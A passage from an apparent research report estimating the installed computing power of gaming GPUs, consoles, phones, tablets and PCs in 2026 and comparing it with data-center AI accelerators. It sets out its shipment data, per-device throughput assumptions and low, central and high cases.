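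Makers shipped nearly 38 million desktop graphics cards in 2022, around 31 million in 2023 and 34.7 million in 2024 (Shilov, *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly*, 2025). Shipments rose to 44.28 million in 2025, the second-highest total of the decade (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share*, 2026).

About 35 million graphics cards shipped in the first nine months of 2026. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 12.5 million for the second quarter, which implies about 11.4 million in the first. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 11.2 million for the third.

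Peddie blames the third-quarter drop on memory prices, which rose because AI demand absorbed the supply. Many gamers had also bought early to avoid the increase. The same report forecasts 33.6 million cards in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025, so the data-center boom is now slowing the growth of the gaming stock as well as outpacing it.

Discrete laptop GPUs are harder to count because Jon Peddie Research does not publish the number shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that about 20 million discrete desktop and laptop GPUs were sold in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting the 12.5 million desktop cards leaves 7.5 million for laptops. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that discrete shipments then fell by 8.4%, which gives about 7.1 million laptop GPUs in the third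 quarter. At that rate, nearly 30 million discrete laptop GPUs would ship each year.

A second method gives a lower estimate of laptop GPU shipments. Jon Peddie Research expects discrete GPUs to be in 25% of PCs. Applying that share to the 65.0 million processors shipped in the third quarter of 2025 gives 16.3 million discrete GPUs. Subtracting the desktop cards shipped in the same period leaves 4.3 million laptop GPUs, or 17 million a year. The calculations below use 25 million for every year. An error of 5 million a year would change the six-year count by 30 million GPUs, but total throughput by only about 5%, because laptop GPUs are slower than desktop cards.

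### From shipments to cards in use

If every card lasts $L$ years, the installed base is the sum of the last $L$ years of shipments. The table shows the installed base at the end of September 2026, calculated this way. It uses assumed shipments of 50 million desktop cards for 2021 and 40 million for each earlier year. When a period includes only part of a year, the table counts the same fraction of that year's shipments.

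| Assumed lifetime | Desktop cards, millions | Laptop GPUs, millions | Total, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 155 | 100 | 255 |
| 6 years | 243 | 150 | 393 |
| 8 years | 323 | 200 | 523 |

Jon Peddie Research seems to assume that desktop graphics cards have a fairly short life. It expects annual shipments to fall by 2.5% a year from 44.8 million in 2025, and 193 million cards to be in use at the end of 2030. That total equals the last 4.7 years of shipments. But the firm has revised its forecasts heavily. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast 119 million cards in use at the end of 2028, while *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased 4.4% from last quarter* forecast 172 million.

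Graphics cards probably stay in use for closer to six years than four, because owners often sell or pass on their old card when they upgrade. NVIDIA's GTX 1060 and GTX 1050 Ti, released in 2016, were still in 1.5% and 1.2% of the PCs in Steam's July 2026 survey.

### The model mix in the Steam survey

Valve, which runs Steam, invites a sample of its users each month to share their hardware details. In the latest survey, for November 2026, the RTX 5070 led with 3.68% of all systems, followed by the RTX 3060 with 3.57%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026) has a much fuller list for July, with the shares of the 30 most common discrete GPUs, which add up to 59% of surveyed systems. It also puts NVIDIA at 72.72% of all systems and close to 90% of discrete GPUs. This implies that about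 81% of systems have a discrete GPU, and the list covers nearly three quarters of those.

The average throughput of the listed GPUs has to be weighted by how common each one is:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of systems with model $i$ and $P_i$ is that model's peak throughput. For example, the RTX 3060 has a share of 3.88% and a peak of 12.7 teraFLOP/s, the RTX 5070 has a share of 3.62% and a peak of 30.9, and the older GTX 1650 has a share of 2.61% and a peak of 3.0. Multiplying each share, in percent, by the model's peak gives 49, 112 and 8. Dividing the sum of these products by the combined share of 10.11 gives a weighted average of 16.7 teraFLOP/s for these three models.

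Repeating this for all 30, with peak rates from makers' specifications, gives 19.0 teraFLOP/s. The table splits the average into groups of models.

| Models | Share of listed GPUs | Average FP32, teraFLOP/s | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 40, RTX 50, Radeon RX 9000 | 56% | 25.1 | 14.2 |
| RTX 30 | 26% | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| GTX 10, GTX 16, RTX 20, Radeon RX 6600 | 17% | 4.7 | 0.8 |

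The newest models provide three quarters of the total throughput. The RTX 5080, an expensive card, makes up less than 3% of the listed GPUs but provides 8% of the throughput. The GTX 1650 is more common but provides less than 1%.

The overall average depends partly on how some specifications are interpreted. An RTX 4060 Laptop GPU peaks at between 9.0 and 14.6 teraFLOP/s, because laptop makers choose how much power it gets, and the average uses 11.6. AMD rates its RX 9070 XT at 48.7 teraFLOP/s by counting two instructions per clock cycle, but the chip can execute two at once only in some combinations. Counting one instruction per cycle for AMD's two RX 9000 cards would lower the overall average from 19.0 to 18.3 teraFLOP/s.

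### How far the survey can be trusted

Some large monthly swings in the Steam survey coincided with reported changes in the mix of users sampled. In February 2026, the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% (Khan, 2026, *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*), alongside a surge in users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese (Club386, 2026, *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack*). A smaller jump took the card to 5.86% in September, when the sample again included more Simplified Chinese users (Schroth, 2026, *September Steam Survey*). By October the RTX 3060 was back in front, which Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributes to another shift in regional participation.

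These swings barely affect the average. Putting the RTX 5070's February share into the July list, and shrinking the other shares to make room, raises the average from 19.0 to 20.2 teraFLOP/s. Updating the July list instead with the three November shares that TechPowerUp gives, including 1.68% for the RX 9070 XT, raises it to 19.2.

The survey's lasting biases matter more, because it covers only people who use Steam and agree to take part. It probably includes too many recent gaming cards and too few basic cards in offices and old family PCs. Valve reported 132 million monthly active users for 2021. Even if that number has since grown by half, only about 160 million users would have a discrete GPU, compared with 393 million discrete GPUs in the six-year estimate. Most discrete GPUs would then be in PCs that are not on Steam in a typical month.

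Internet cafés can also distort the sample. Many customers log in on the same PC, so a count of users gives café graphics cards more weight than a count of cards would. In 2018 Valve corrected its survey after overcounting café customers for several months.

The average needs a separate correction for laptops, which account for 17% of the GPUs in the July list but 38% of those in the six-year shipment estimate. The shares differ partly because NVIDIA used the same names for laptop and desktop versions of the GTX 1060 and several other older models. The listed laptop GPUs average 11.9 teraFLOP/s, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Raising the laptop share to 38% lowers the overall average from 19.0 to 17.2 teraFLOP/s.

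### Total throughput of the cards

The next table gives each age group of cards its own throughput, rounded from the survey. Multiplying the survey average by the eight-year installed base would treat hundreds of millions of old cards as if they were as fast as the ones active gamers use today.

The estimate for the newest group is 20 teraFLOP/s per card, below the 25 for recent models, because the group includes more laptops and some RTX 30 cards that were still on sale in 2023. The middle group is two thirds RTX 30 cards and one third older models, so its estimate is about 12 teraFLOP/s per card. The estimate for the oldest group is about 5.

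| Period of sale | GPUs, millions | FP32 each, teraFLOP/s | Dense FP16 on matrix units each, teraFLOP/s | Total FP32, exaFLOP/s | Total dense FP16, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2026 | 255 | 20 | 80 | 5,100 | 20,400 |
| October 2020 to September 2022 | 138 | 12 | 40 | 1,660 | 5,500 |
| October 2018 to September 2020 | 130 | 5 | 9 | 650 | 1,200 |

The first two rows together average 17.2 teraFLOP/s in FP32, the same as the survey figure after the laptop correction. This match suggests that the arithmetic is correct, but it does not independently confirm the figure, because both numbers come from the same survey.

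Assuming that cards stay in use for eight years instead of four doubles the number of cards but adds only 45% to their total FP32 throughput and 33% to their FP16 throughput. The speed of cards sold since late 2022 is a much bigger source of uncertainty than lifetime, because those cards provide most of the total under any assumed lifetime.

Matrix units run dense FP16 at four times the FP32 rate on RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards and AMD's RX 9000 series, and at eight times on the RTX 20 series, the first GeForce cards with matrix units. GTX 10 and GTX 16 cards and the RX 6600 have no matrix units, so they count as zero in the FP16 columns. This lowers the per-card figure to 40 teraFLOP/s for the middle group and 9 teraFLOP/s for the oldest.

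Some of these older cards can still run FP16 on their ordinary cores. GTX 16 cards run it at twice their FP32 rate, while most GTX 10 cards run it at only 1/64 of theirs. Even if all of the roughly 150 million cards without matrix units ran FP16 at 10 teraFLOP/s, they would add only 1,500 exaFLOP/s, or less than 6%, to the eight-year total.

The three cases combine a lifetime with an allowance for the survey's tilt toward faster cards:

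- **Low:** cards last four years and are 30% slower than the table assumes, which gives 3,600 exaFLOP/s in FP32 and 14,300 in FP16.
- **Central:** cards last six years and are 15% slower, which gives 5,700 and 22,000.
- **High:** cards last eight years and are as fast as the table assumes, which gives 7,400 and 27,100.

Each allowance is a judgment because no public survey covers discrete GPUs outside Steam. The FP16 figures also assume that the GPUs keep running totals in 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the central case drops to about 11,000 exaFLOP/s.

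### PlayStation, Xbox and Switch

Consoles are easier to count because each generation has only a few models. Sony had sold about 92 million PlayStation 5s by the end of 2025. Its last published figure for the PlayStation 4 was about 117 million. Nintendo had sold about 155 million of the original Switch and 17 million of the Switch 2, which came out in June 2025. Microsoft no longer publishes Xbox sales, so the figures of 58 million for the Xbox One and 30 million for the Xbox Series are rough outside estimates.

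The peak rates follow from core counts and clock speeds, as for graphics cards. The PlayStation 5 has 2,304 graphics cores at up to 2.23 GHz, for a peak of 10.3 teraFLOP/s. The original Switch has 256 cores at 0.768 GHz when docked, for a peak of 0.39 teraFLOP/s. The Xbox Series figure of 7 teraFLOP/s is a weighted average of the Series S (4.0) and the Series X (about 12.2), with somewhat more weight on the cheaper Series S.

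| Console | Sold, millions | FP32 each, teraFLOP/s | All sold, exaFLOP/s | Assumed in use, millions | In use, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | 117 | 1.84 | 215 | 50 | 92 |
| PlayStation 5 | 92 | 10.3 | 948 | 83 | 855 |
| Xbox One | 58 | 1.3 | 75 | 20 | 26 |
| Xbox Series | 30 | 7 | 210 | 27 | 189 |
| Switch | 155 | 0.39 | 60 | 90 | 35 |
| Switch 2 | 17 | 3.1 | 53 | 17 | 53 |

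The consoles in use have a combined computing power of about 1,250 exaFLOP/s, two thirds of it from the PlayStation 5. The original Switch is the most common console in the table, but all 155 million together would have only as much computing power as 6 million PlayStation 5s. Errors in how many old consoles are still in use therefore barely change the total. The total would be about 1,600 exaFLOP/s if it included every console ever sold in these lines, and about 1,000 if it included only the three newest lines and a fifth of the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles were out of use.

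The table leaves out 2026 sales, and 10 million more PlayStation 5s would add about 100 exaFLOP/s. It also counts the faster mid-generation models, such as the PlayStation 4 Pro, as standard ones. If a fifth of the PlayStation 4s in use were Pros, at 4.2 teraFLOP/s each, the total would rise by only 24 exaFLOP/s.

Consoles contribute much less than graphics cards in the formats used for AI. The Switch 2 is the only console in the table with matrix units, and 17 million consoles at about 12 teraFLOP/s each provide roughly 200 exaFLOP/s in dense FP16. The PlayStation 5, the Xbox Series and the original Switch can run FP16 on their ordinary cores at twice their FP32 rate, which gives a combined total of about 2,200 exaFLOP/s. Including that would add a tenth to the central total for graphics cards, but it is a rate for ordinary cores, while the figures for data-center chips are matrix-unit rates.

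The PlayStation 5 Pro, released in late 2024, is an exception among Sony's consoles. Sony rates it at 300 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic for its image-sharpening software. Sony has not published sales figures for it, but five million units would provide 1,500 exa-operations per second, about 3% of gaming cards' combined 8-bit throughput.

### The gaming total

The totals below combine cards and consoles. The H100-equivalents are based on FP16 rates, but 8-bit rates would give nearly the same number, because almost all the cards with matrix units, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in FP16.

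| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, FP32, exaFLOP/s | 3,600 | 5,700 | 7,400 |
| Consoles, FP32, exaFLOP/s | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,600 |
| **Total, FP32, exaFLOP/s** | 4,600 | 6,950 | 9,000 |
| Graphics cards, dense FP16, exaFLOP/s | 14,300 | 22,000 | 27,100 |
| Consoles, dense FP16, exaFLOP/s | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total, dense FP16, exaFLOP/s** | 14,500 | 22,200 | 27,300 |
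| Total, million H100e | 15 | 22 | 28 |

Even the low case for gaming hardware is more than double the FP32 computing power of all the accelerators sold by September 2026, which is 1,300–1,800 exaFLOP/s. The accelerators' 42,000 exaFLOP/s in dense FP16 is well above even the high case for gaming hardware.

Consoles make up 18% of the central FP32 total but only 1% of the FP16 total. An estimate based on FP32 ratings therefore also overstates consoles' share of gaming computing power.

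### Folding@home

The largest amount of this hardware known to have worked together was a tiny fraction of the total. It belonged to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move using spare computing power on volunteers' machines. Many people joined in early 2020 to help research on COVID-19. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the project's peak throughput at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (2.43 exaFLOP/s), more than the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined at the time.

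In 2020, Folding@home reached about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, which matches the nominal FP32 throughput of about 190,000 RTX 3060s or 36,000 H100s. That is 0.035% of the central estimate of gaming hardware's total FP32 throughput in 2026, but the stock was much smaller in 2020. If the world then had 400 million discrete GPUs averaging 4 teraFLOP/s, they could reach 1,600 exaFLOP/s, and Folding@home had the equivalent of about 0.15% of that. The project used a smaller share of gaming-card capacity than this, because it also ran on volunteers' CPUs.

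Folding@home had unusually strong public appeal and a task that suits scattered machines, because each computer can work on its own piece of a simulation for hours and then send back a small result. Training an AI model across many machines normally requires them to exchange large updates repeatedly, and Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at only about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

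Newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of 100 or more, and several groups have used them to train models with billions of parameters over the internet. But the largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 had an effective throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, little more than a third of Folding@home's peak.

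## Phones, tablets and laptops

About 4.7 billion smartphones, 0.7 billion tablets and 1.5 billion PCs were in use in September 2026. Their NPUs had a combined peak of about 67,000 exa-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly four fifths of the total for all the data-center accelerators sold by then. Their integrated GPUs had a combined peak of about 13,000 exaFLOP/s in FP16, less than a third of the accelerators' total. Both totals are calculated estimates, rougher than those for gaming cards because phones have no equivalent of the Steam survey. The 8-bit total could be anywhere from 41,000 to 99,000 exa-operations per second.

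### How many devices are in use

Published smartphone counts range from about 4.2 billion to 7.5 billion. In *Global smartphone installed base will continue to expand until 2029*, a report for the market research firm Counterpoint, Kang (2025) forecasts 4.391 billion smartphones in use in 2028 and growth of about 1.8% a year. Working backwards at that rate gives 4.16 billion for 2025 and 4.24 billion for 2026. The network equipment maker Ericsson (2026) counts 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions at the end of 2025, but subscriptions can outnumber phones because many people have several and operators take time to delete inactive ones.

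Counterpoint's other figures suggest that 4.2 billion may be too low. According to SamMobile (2026), the firm estimates that Apple has about 24% of active smartphones and Samsung about 19%, and that each has more than a billion. With a base of 4.2 billion, Apple would have 1.0 billion phones but Samsung only 0.8 billion. Samsung would reach a billion only if the base were about 5.3 billion. GSMA Intelligence's *Global Smartphone Market* gives shares of 20.7% for Samsung and 19.6% for Apple. If each has a billion phones, those shares imply a base of around 5 billion.

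Shipments suggest a number in between. Makers shipped about 4.7 billion phones in the four years to September 2026, based on yearly totals in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and more recent figures from Counterpoint. Owners now replace their phones after nearly four years, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*, and more of the old phones go to a second owner. By coincidence, 4.7 billion people also use mobile internet on their own device, according to the operators' association GSMA (2025). The calculations below use 4.7 billion phones, with 4.2 and 5.2 billion as the low and high cases.

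Apple's count of its active devices helps rule out the highest estimate, 7.5 billion smartphones in use. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, including iPhones, iPads, Macs and watches, up from 2.35 billion a year earlier, according to AppleInsider. If 7.5 billion smartphones were in use and Apple made 24% of them, there would be 1.8 billion iPhones, leaving only about 0.7 billion for all other Apple devices. A base of 4.2 to 5.2 billion smartphones would imply 1.0 to 1.25 billion iPhones, which is more plausible. This comparison cannot show whether 4.2 or 5.2 billion is closer to the true number.

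PCs and tablets are harder to count. Microsoft has said that about 1.4 billion Windows devices are active each month. At the quarterly rate Jon Peddie Research reported for late 2025, makers sell roughly 260 million PC processors a year, so 1.4 billion is a little over five years of sales. Adding about 130 million recent Macs gives about 1.5 billion PCs. The estimate of 0.7 billion tablets assumes that about 140 million are sold each year and that they last five years. Ericsson's count of 330 million "mobile PC, tablet and mobile router" subscriptions is much smaller because it leaves out devices that connect only by Wi-Fi.

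### The 2026 fall in phone shipments

Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 13.9% in 2026 to 1.08 billion, the lowest on record. In August the firm changed its forecast to a 14.3% fall, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长* (2026), and in late November it returned to 13.9%.

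Phone shipments fell because of the same memory shortage that cut graphics-card shipments. Memory makers have given priority to AI and server customers, who pay more, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). The market research firm IDC reported in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. It counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier. Singh (2026), in *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, reported that shipments that quarter were the lowest in 14 years.

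Forecasts for 2027 have worsened. In August, Counterpoint expected a further fall of 1.4%, but by November it expected 6%. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) reports a forecast of 953 million phones for 2027, which implies about 1.09 billion for 2026.

The shortage affects the number of phones sold much more than their total computing power. Counterpoint's forecast implies 174 million fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, but most of the lost sales are of cheap models with slow chips. Shipments of phones that can run generative AI models on the device still rise, from about 450 million in 2025 to 486 million in 2026. But the shortage does slow growth in computing power. Counterpoint expects some makers to use older processors to save money, and IDC finds that many buyers are keeping their phones longer.

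### CPU, GPU and NPU

A phone or laptop chip has three parts that can do AI arithmetic. The CPU has a handful of fast, flexible cores that run the operating system and apps. The integrated GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that draw the screen and can also process large grids of numbers, usually in FP32 or FP16. The NPU consists mainly of multiply-add units for low-precision numbers. IDC (2024) explains that NPUs run language models faster than CPUs and use less power.

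Intel advertises up to 120 TOPS for the fastest of its Core Ultra 200V laptop chips, released in 2024. The GPU provides 67 of these, the NPU 48 and the CPU 5. The GPU is faster than the NPU because it has matrix units. In most phones the GPU has none, and the NPU has by far the highest 8-bit rate.

A chip usually cannot sustain the sum of the three, because they share one power supply, one cooling system and one pool of memory. Most versions of the Intel chip have a base power of 17 watts for the whole chip. Phones have even tighter limits because they have no fan. Counterpoint Research's *Generative AI Phone Industry Whitepaper* (2024), written with the phone-chip maker MediaTek, puts the power budget for a phone's AI unit at one to two watts.

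Memory sets an even lower limit for some tasks. According to the same white paper, MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 runs a language model with 7 billion parameters at up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 3.5 GB, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for each token, so 20 tokens per second requires about 70 GB per second. The fastest memory the chip supports delivers about 77 GB per second over the 64-bit connection typical of phones. At two operations per parameter, the model needs only 0.28 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of a good NPU's rating, so using the GPU as well would hardly speed it up.

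The totals below therefore count GPUs in FP16 and NPUs in INT8 separately, because adding them would also mix different kinds of operations. The totals exclude CPUs, which contribute little.

### From flagship ratings to the whole base

The NPU ratings that makers advertise come from their most expensive phones. Counterpoint Research's *The Ecosystem Driving AI’s Democratization in Smartphones* (2025) put flagship chips at more than 40 TOPS in January 2025 and projected a maximum of 70 by 2027. Samsung's Exynos 2600 may already exceed 70, with an estimated 66 to 85 TOPS. If every phone in use had a 60 TOPS NPU, the world's phones would total 282,000 exa-operations per second, more than three times the data-center AI accelerators' 83,000. The central estimate below is less than a fifth of that total.

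The number of phones sold as capable of generative AI (GenAI) is a better starting point. IDC's *Worldwide Generative AI Smartphone Shipments Forecast to Reach 70% of the Market* (2024) counts phones with an NPU of at least 30 TOPS in INT8. Counterpoint defines them more loosely, by what the phone can do. It estimates that they made up 36% of shipments in 2025 and will make up 45% in 2026. A Counterpoint white paper puts the 2024 share at about 20%, almost twice the 11% that Counterpoint Research (2024) had forecast that April.

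| Period | Phones shipped, millions | GenAI-capable share | GenAI-capable phones, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,223 | 20% | 245 |
| 2025 | 1,254 | 36% | 451 |
| January to September 2026 | 810 | 45% | 365 |
| **Total** | 3,287 | 32% | 1,061 |

The last row of shipments is three quarters of the year's forecast. Few of these phones are old enough for their owners to have scrapped them, so roughly 1.06 billion, or 23% of the base, should still be in use.

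Other firms' figures for 2024 and 2025 are close to the table's 696 million. Gartner (2025) gives 260 million GenAI phones for 2024 and 369 million for 2025, or about 630 million in total, and IDC's 2024 forecast implies 640 million. But a GenAI phone does not necessarily have a fast NPU. Gartner expected only 41% of its "basic" GenAI phones to have an NPU in 2025, compared with almost all premium ones.

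Apple's chips are a large part of this group, and Apple rates the NPUs in the A17 Pro and A18 at 35 TOPS. Top Android phones are faster and many cheaper GenAI phones are slower, so 35 TOPS is a reasonable average. The low case uses 25 TOPS, just below IDC's threshold, and the high case uses 45 TOPS.

The other 3.6 billion phones have no such dividing line, so how to split them is a matter of judgment. About half are older flagships and mid-range phones, including most iPhones sold before 2024. Apple rated the NPU at 11 TOPS in the A14 chip (2020), 15.8 in the A15 and 17 in the A16. Comparable Android phones vary widely, and many mid-range ones are slower, so the central estimate for this group is 8 TOPS per phone. The remaining phones are cheap or very old, and many have no NPU, so they are counted at 1 TOPS each and add almost nothing to the total.

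The jump from 17 TOPS for the A16 to 35 for the A17 Pro is probably partly due to a change in number format. Apple rated the M3, a Mac chip of the same generation as the A17 Pro, at only 18 TOPS, most likely because the phone figure is for 8-bit operations and the Mac figure is for 16-bit ones.

### What phone GPUs add

Shen and colleagues estimate that all the phones sold from 2020 to 2024 had a combined computing power of 9,278 exaFLOP/s, including 2,758 exaFLOP/s for those sold in 2024. The estimate seems to be based on GPU ratings. They do not state the number format, but it is most likely FP32, because they compare the total with the FP32 rating of an H100.

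Shen and colleagues' method gives the fastest phones far too much weight. For each brand, they multiply the number of phones shipped by the midpoint of a range of chip speeds. Samsung's range for 2024 is 3.38 to 3.41 teraFLOP/s, the speed of its best phones that year, but they apply it to all 223 million phones the company shipped, most of which were cheaper models with much slower GPUs. The range for Xiaomi and OPPO is 3.38 to 4.95 teraFLOP/s. Together, the three brands account for 40% of the phones shipped but 69% of the estimated computing power.

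Dividing the 2024 total by shipments gives 2.26 teraFLOP/s per phone, but Shen and colleagues give an average of 1.38 in their text. Using 1.38 would cut the year's total to 1,690 exaFLOP/s. A rough correction gives a similar average. If a quarter of the phones from those three brands were flagships and the rest reached 0.7 teraFLOP/s, the average for all brands would be 1.3. The five-year total also includes phones that people have since thrown away.

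Android phones' GPUs generally run FP16 at twice their FP32 rate, so a top model from 2024 reaches about 7 teraFLOP/s or more in FP16. Recent iPhones mostly run both formats at the same rate, a little over 2 teraFLOP/s. The iPhone 17 series, released in September 2025, is an exception because Apple added matrix units to the GPU, which raise its peak roughly fourfold in the Pro models.

If 45% of GenAI phones are iPhones, 20% are Android flagships and the other 35% are upper mid-range phones with about 3 teraFLOP/s each, the average is about 3.4 teraFLOP/s without the iPhone 17's matrix units and 4.4 with them. The central case uses 4 teraFLOP/s.

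| Phones | In use, billions (low / central / high) | GPU, FP16, teraFLOP/s each | NPU, INT8, TOPS each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-capable | 1.06 / 1.06 / 1.06 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 25 / 35 / 45 |
| Older flagships and mid-range | 1.5 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 1 / 1.5 / 2 | 5 / 8 / 12 |
| Budget and very old | 1.6 / 1.8 / 2.1 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 |

In the central case, phones have a combined computing power of 53,300 exa-operations per second in INT8 and 7,500 exaFLOP/s in FP16. GenAI phones provide 70% of the INT8 total and 57% of the FP16 total.

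### The Counterpoint and MediaTek estimate

For comparison, Counterpoint estimated in the 2024 white paper that the world's GenAI phones would have a combined AI computing power of more than 50,000 exa-operations per second (EOPS) by 2027. The white paper does not give a number format for this total. If it is INT8, like most phone ratings, 50,000 EOPS equals about 25 million H100s at 1,979 trillion operations per second each.

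Counterpoint also forecast an installed base of 1.23 billion GenAI phones for 2027, so the phones would need to average 41 TOPS each. That is high for a mixed group. Flagships were at about that level in early 2025, and Gartner expected more than 40 TOPS to become standard in premium phones only by 2027. The white paper also overestimated flagships, predicting that they would pass 60 TOPS by 2025.

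However, Counterpoint underestimated the number of GenAI phones. It now expects them to make up 52% of shipments in 2027, compared with 43% in the white paper. Even after the fall in the market, makers would have shipped about 1.7 billion of them between 2024 and the end of 2027. An average of 29 TOPS per phone would bring the total to 50,000 EOPS, so the original forecast may turn out to be about right even though both of its inputs were wrong.

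Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint, MediaTek and Industry Partners Release Generative AI Phone Industry Whitepaper* (2024) gives an installed base of more than "12 billion" generative AI phones by 2027 in its opening summary, but more than 1 billion in the text below. The larger number is almost certainly an error for 1.2 billion, since it is more than twice the number of all smartphones in use. Anyone using these forecasts should check which phone count they have, because 12 billion phones at 41 TOPS each would total nearly 500,000 EOPS.

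### AI laptops, Macs and tablets

Most PCs in use have no NPU. The first Intel and AMD laptop chips with NPUs were rated at roughly 10 to 16 TOPS. In 2024 Microsoft set a minimum of 40 TOPS for laptops sold under its Copilot+ label, and Intel, AMD and Qualcomm all released chips that meet it, most of them rated at 40 to 50 TOPS.

About 215 million PCs with NPUs are in use, assuming they made up 15% of PC sales in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 50% in the first nine months of 2026. The low and high cases use 150 million and 300 million. With a mix of the two generations, they average about 30 TOPS each.

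The Intel chip's GPU performs 67 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 33 teraFLOP/s in FP16, which is more than ten times the rate of an ordinary office PC's integrated GPU. Most AI laptops have slower GPUs because they lack matrix units, so the central case assumes 10 teraFLOP/s. At that rate, 215 million AI PCs have more total GPU throughput than the 1.2 billion PCs without an NPU, at about 1.5 teraFLOP/s each. Neither total includes the discrete GPUs in gaming laptops and desktops.

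Apple's M-series chips, used in Macs since late 2020, all have an NPU. Apple rates it at 11 TOPS in the M1, 15.8 in the M2, 18 in the M3 and 38 in the M4. GPU performance varies more between models. The basic M1 reaches 2.6 teraFLOP/s and the M1 Max 10.4, though both have the same 11 TOPS NPU. M-series chips before the M5 run FP16 at about the same rate as FP32, so their advantage over other laptops is smaller in FP16. The M5, which came out in October 2025, has matrix units in its GPU, but only a minority of Macs have an M5 so far.

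Tablets range from iPads with the same M-series chips as Macs to cheap Android models with no NPU. The tablet average of 6 TOPS is the least certain figure in the next table, but tablets are a small part of the total.

| Devices | In use, millions (low / central / high) | GPU, FP16, teraFLOP/s each | NPU, INT8, TOPS each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 600 / 700 / 800 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 10 |
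| PCs without an NPU | 1,200 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 1 / 1.5 / 2.5 | none |
| AI PCs, except Macs | 150 / 215 / 300 | 7 / 10 / 15 | 20 / 30 / 40 |
| M-series Macs | 120 / 130 / 140 | 4 / 5 / 7 | 15 / 20 / 25 |

### The combined total

Multiplying each count by the matching rate gives the totals below. The range is wide because the low case sets every input low and the high case sets every input high.

| | GPUs, FP16, exaFLOP/s (low / central / high) | NPUs, INT8, exa-operations per second (low / central / high) |
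|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5,000 / 7,500 / 11,400 | 34,800 / 53,300 / 75,900 |
| Tablets | 500 / 800 / 1,600 | 1,800 / 4,200 / 8,000 |
| PCs without an NPU | 1,200 / 1,800 / 3,000 | none |
| AI PCs, except Macs | 1,100 / 2,200 / 4,500 | 3,000 / 6,500 / 12,000 |
| M-series Macs | 500 / 700 / 1,000 | 1,800 / 2,600 / 3,500 |
| **Total** | 8,300 / 13,000 / 21,500 | 41,400 / 66,600 / 99,400 |

The NPU total is 34 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in the central case, with a range of 21 to 50 million. Makers had sold about 42 million H100e of data-center accelerators by the same date. These nominal 8-bit figures give some support to the view in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) that edge devices are comparable to the cloud.

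The total depends heavily on the average NPU speed of GenAI phones. Changing that average by 10 TOPS changes the total by 10,600 exa-operations per second, or 16%. Adding half a billion budget phones would raise the total by less than 1%, so the disagreement over how many smartphones exist matters very little if the extra phones are budget models.

The GPU total is less comparable to the accelerators' 42,000 exaFLOP/s, because most of the GPU total comes from ordinary cores, and the gaming total left out those cores' FP16 rates. In FP32, the devices and the accelerators both use ordinary cores. Phones, tablets and PCs total roughly 7,000 exaFLOP/s in FP32, about as much as gaming hardware and four to five times as much as the accelerators.

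## Vehicles and other embedded devices

Cars collectively have much less computing power than phones. The driver-assistance and dashboard chips on the road in September 2026 had a combined peak of roughly 6,000 exa-operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic, equal to about 3 million H100s. That is 7% of the total for data-center accelerators and 9% of the total for NPUs in phones, tablets and laptops. Tesla's cars account for nearly a third of the vehicle total. These figures are estimates, and several of the device counts used to calculate them are assumptions.

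### What a driver-assistance computer does

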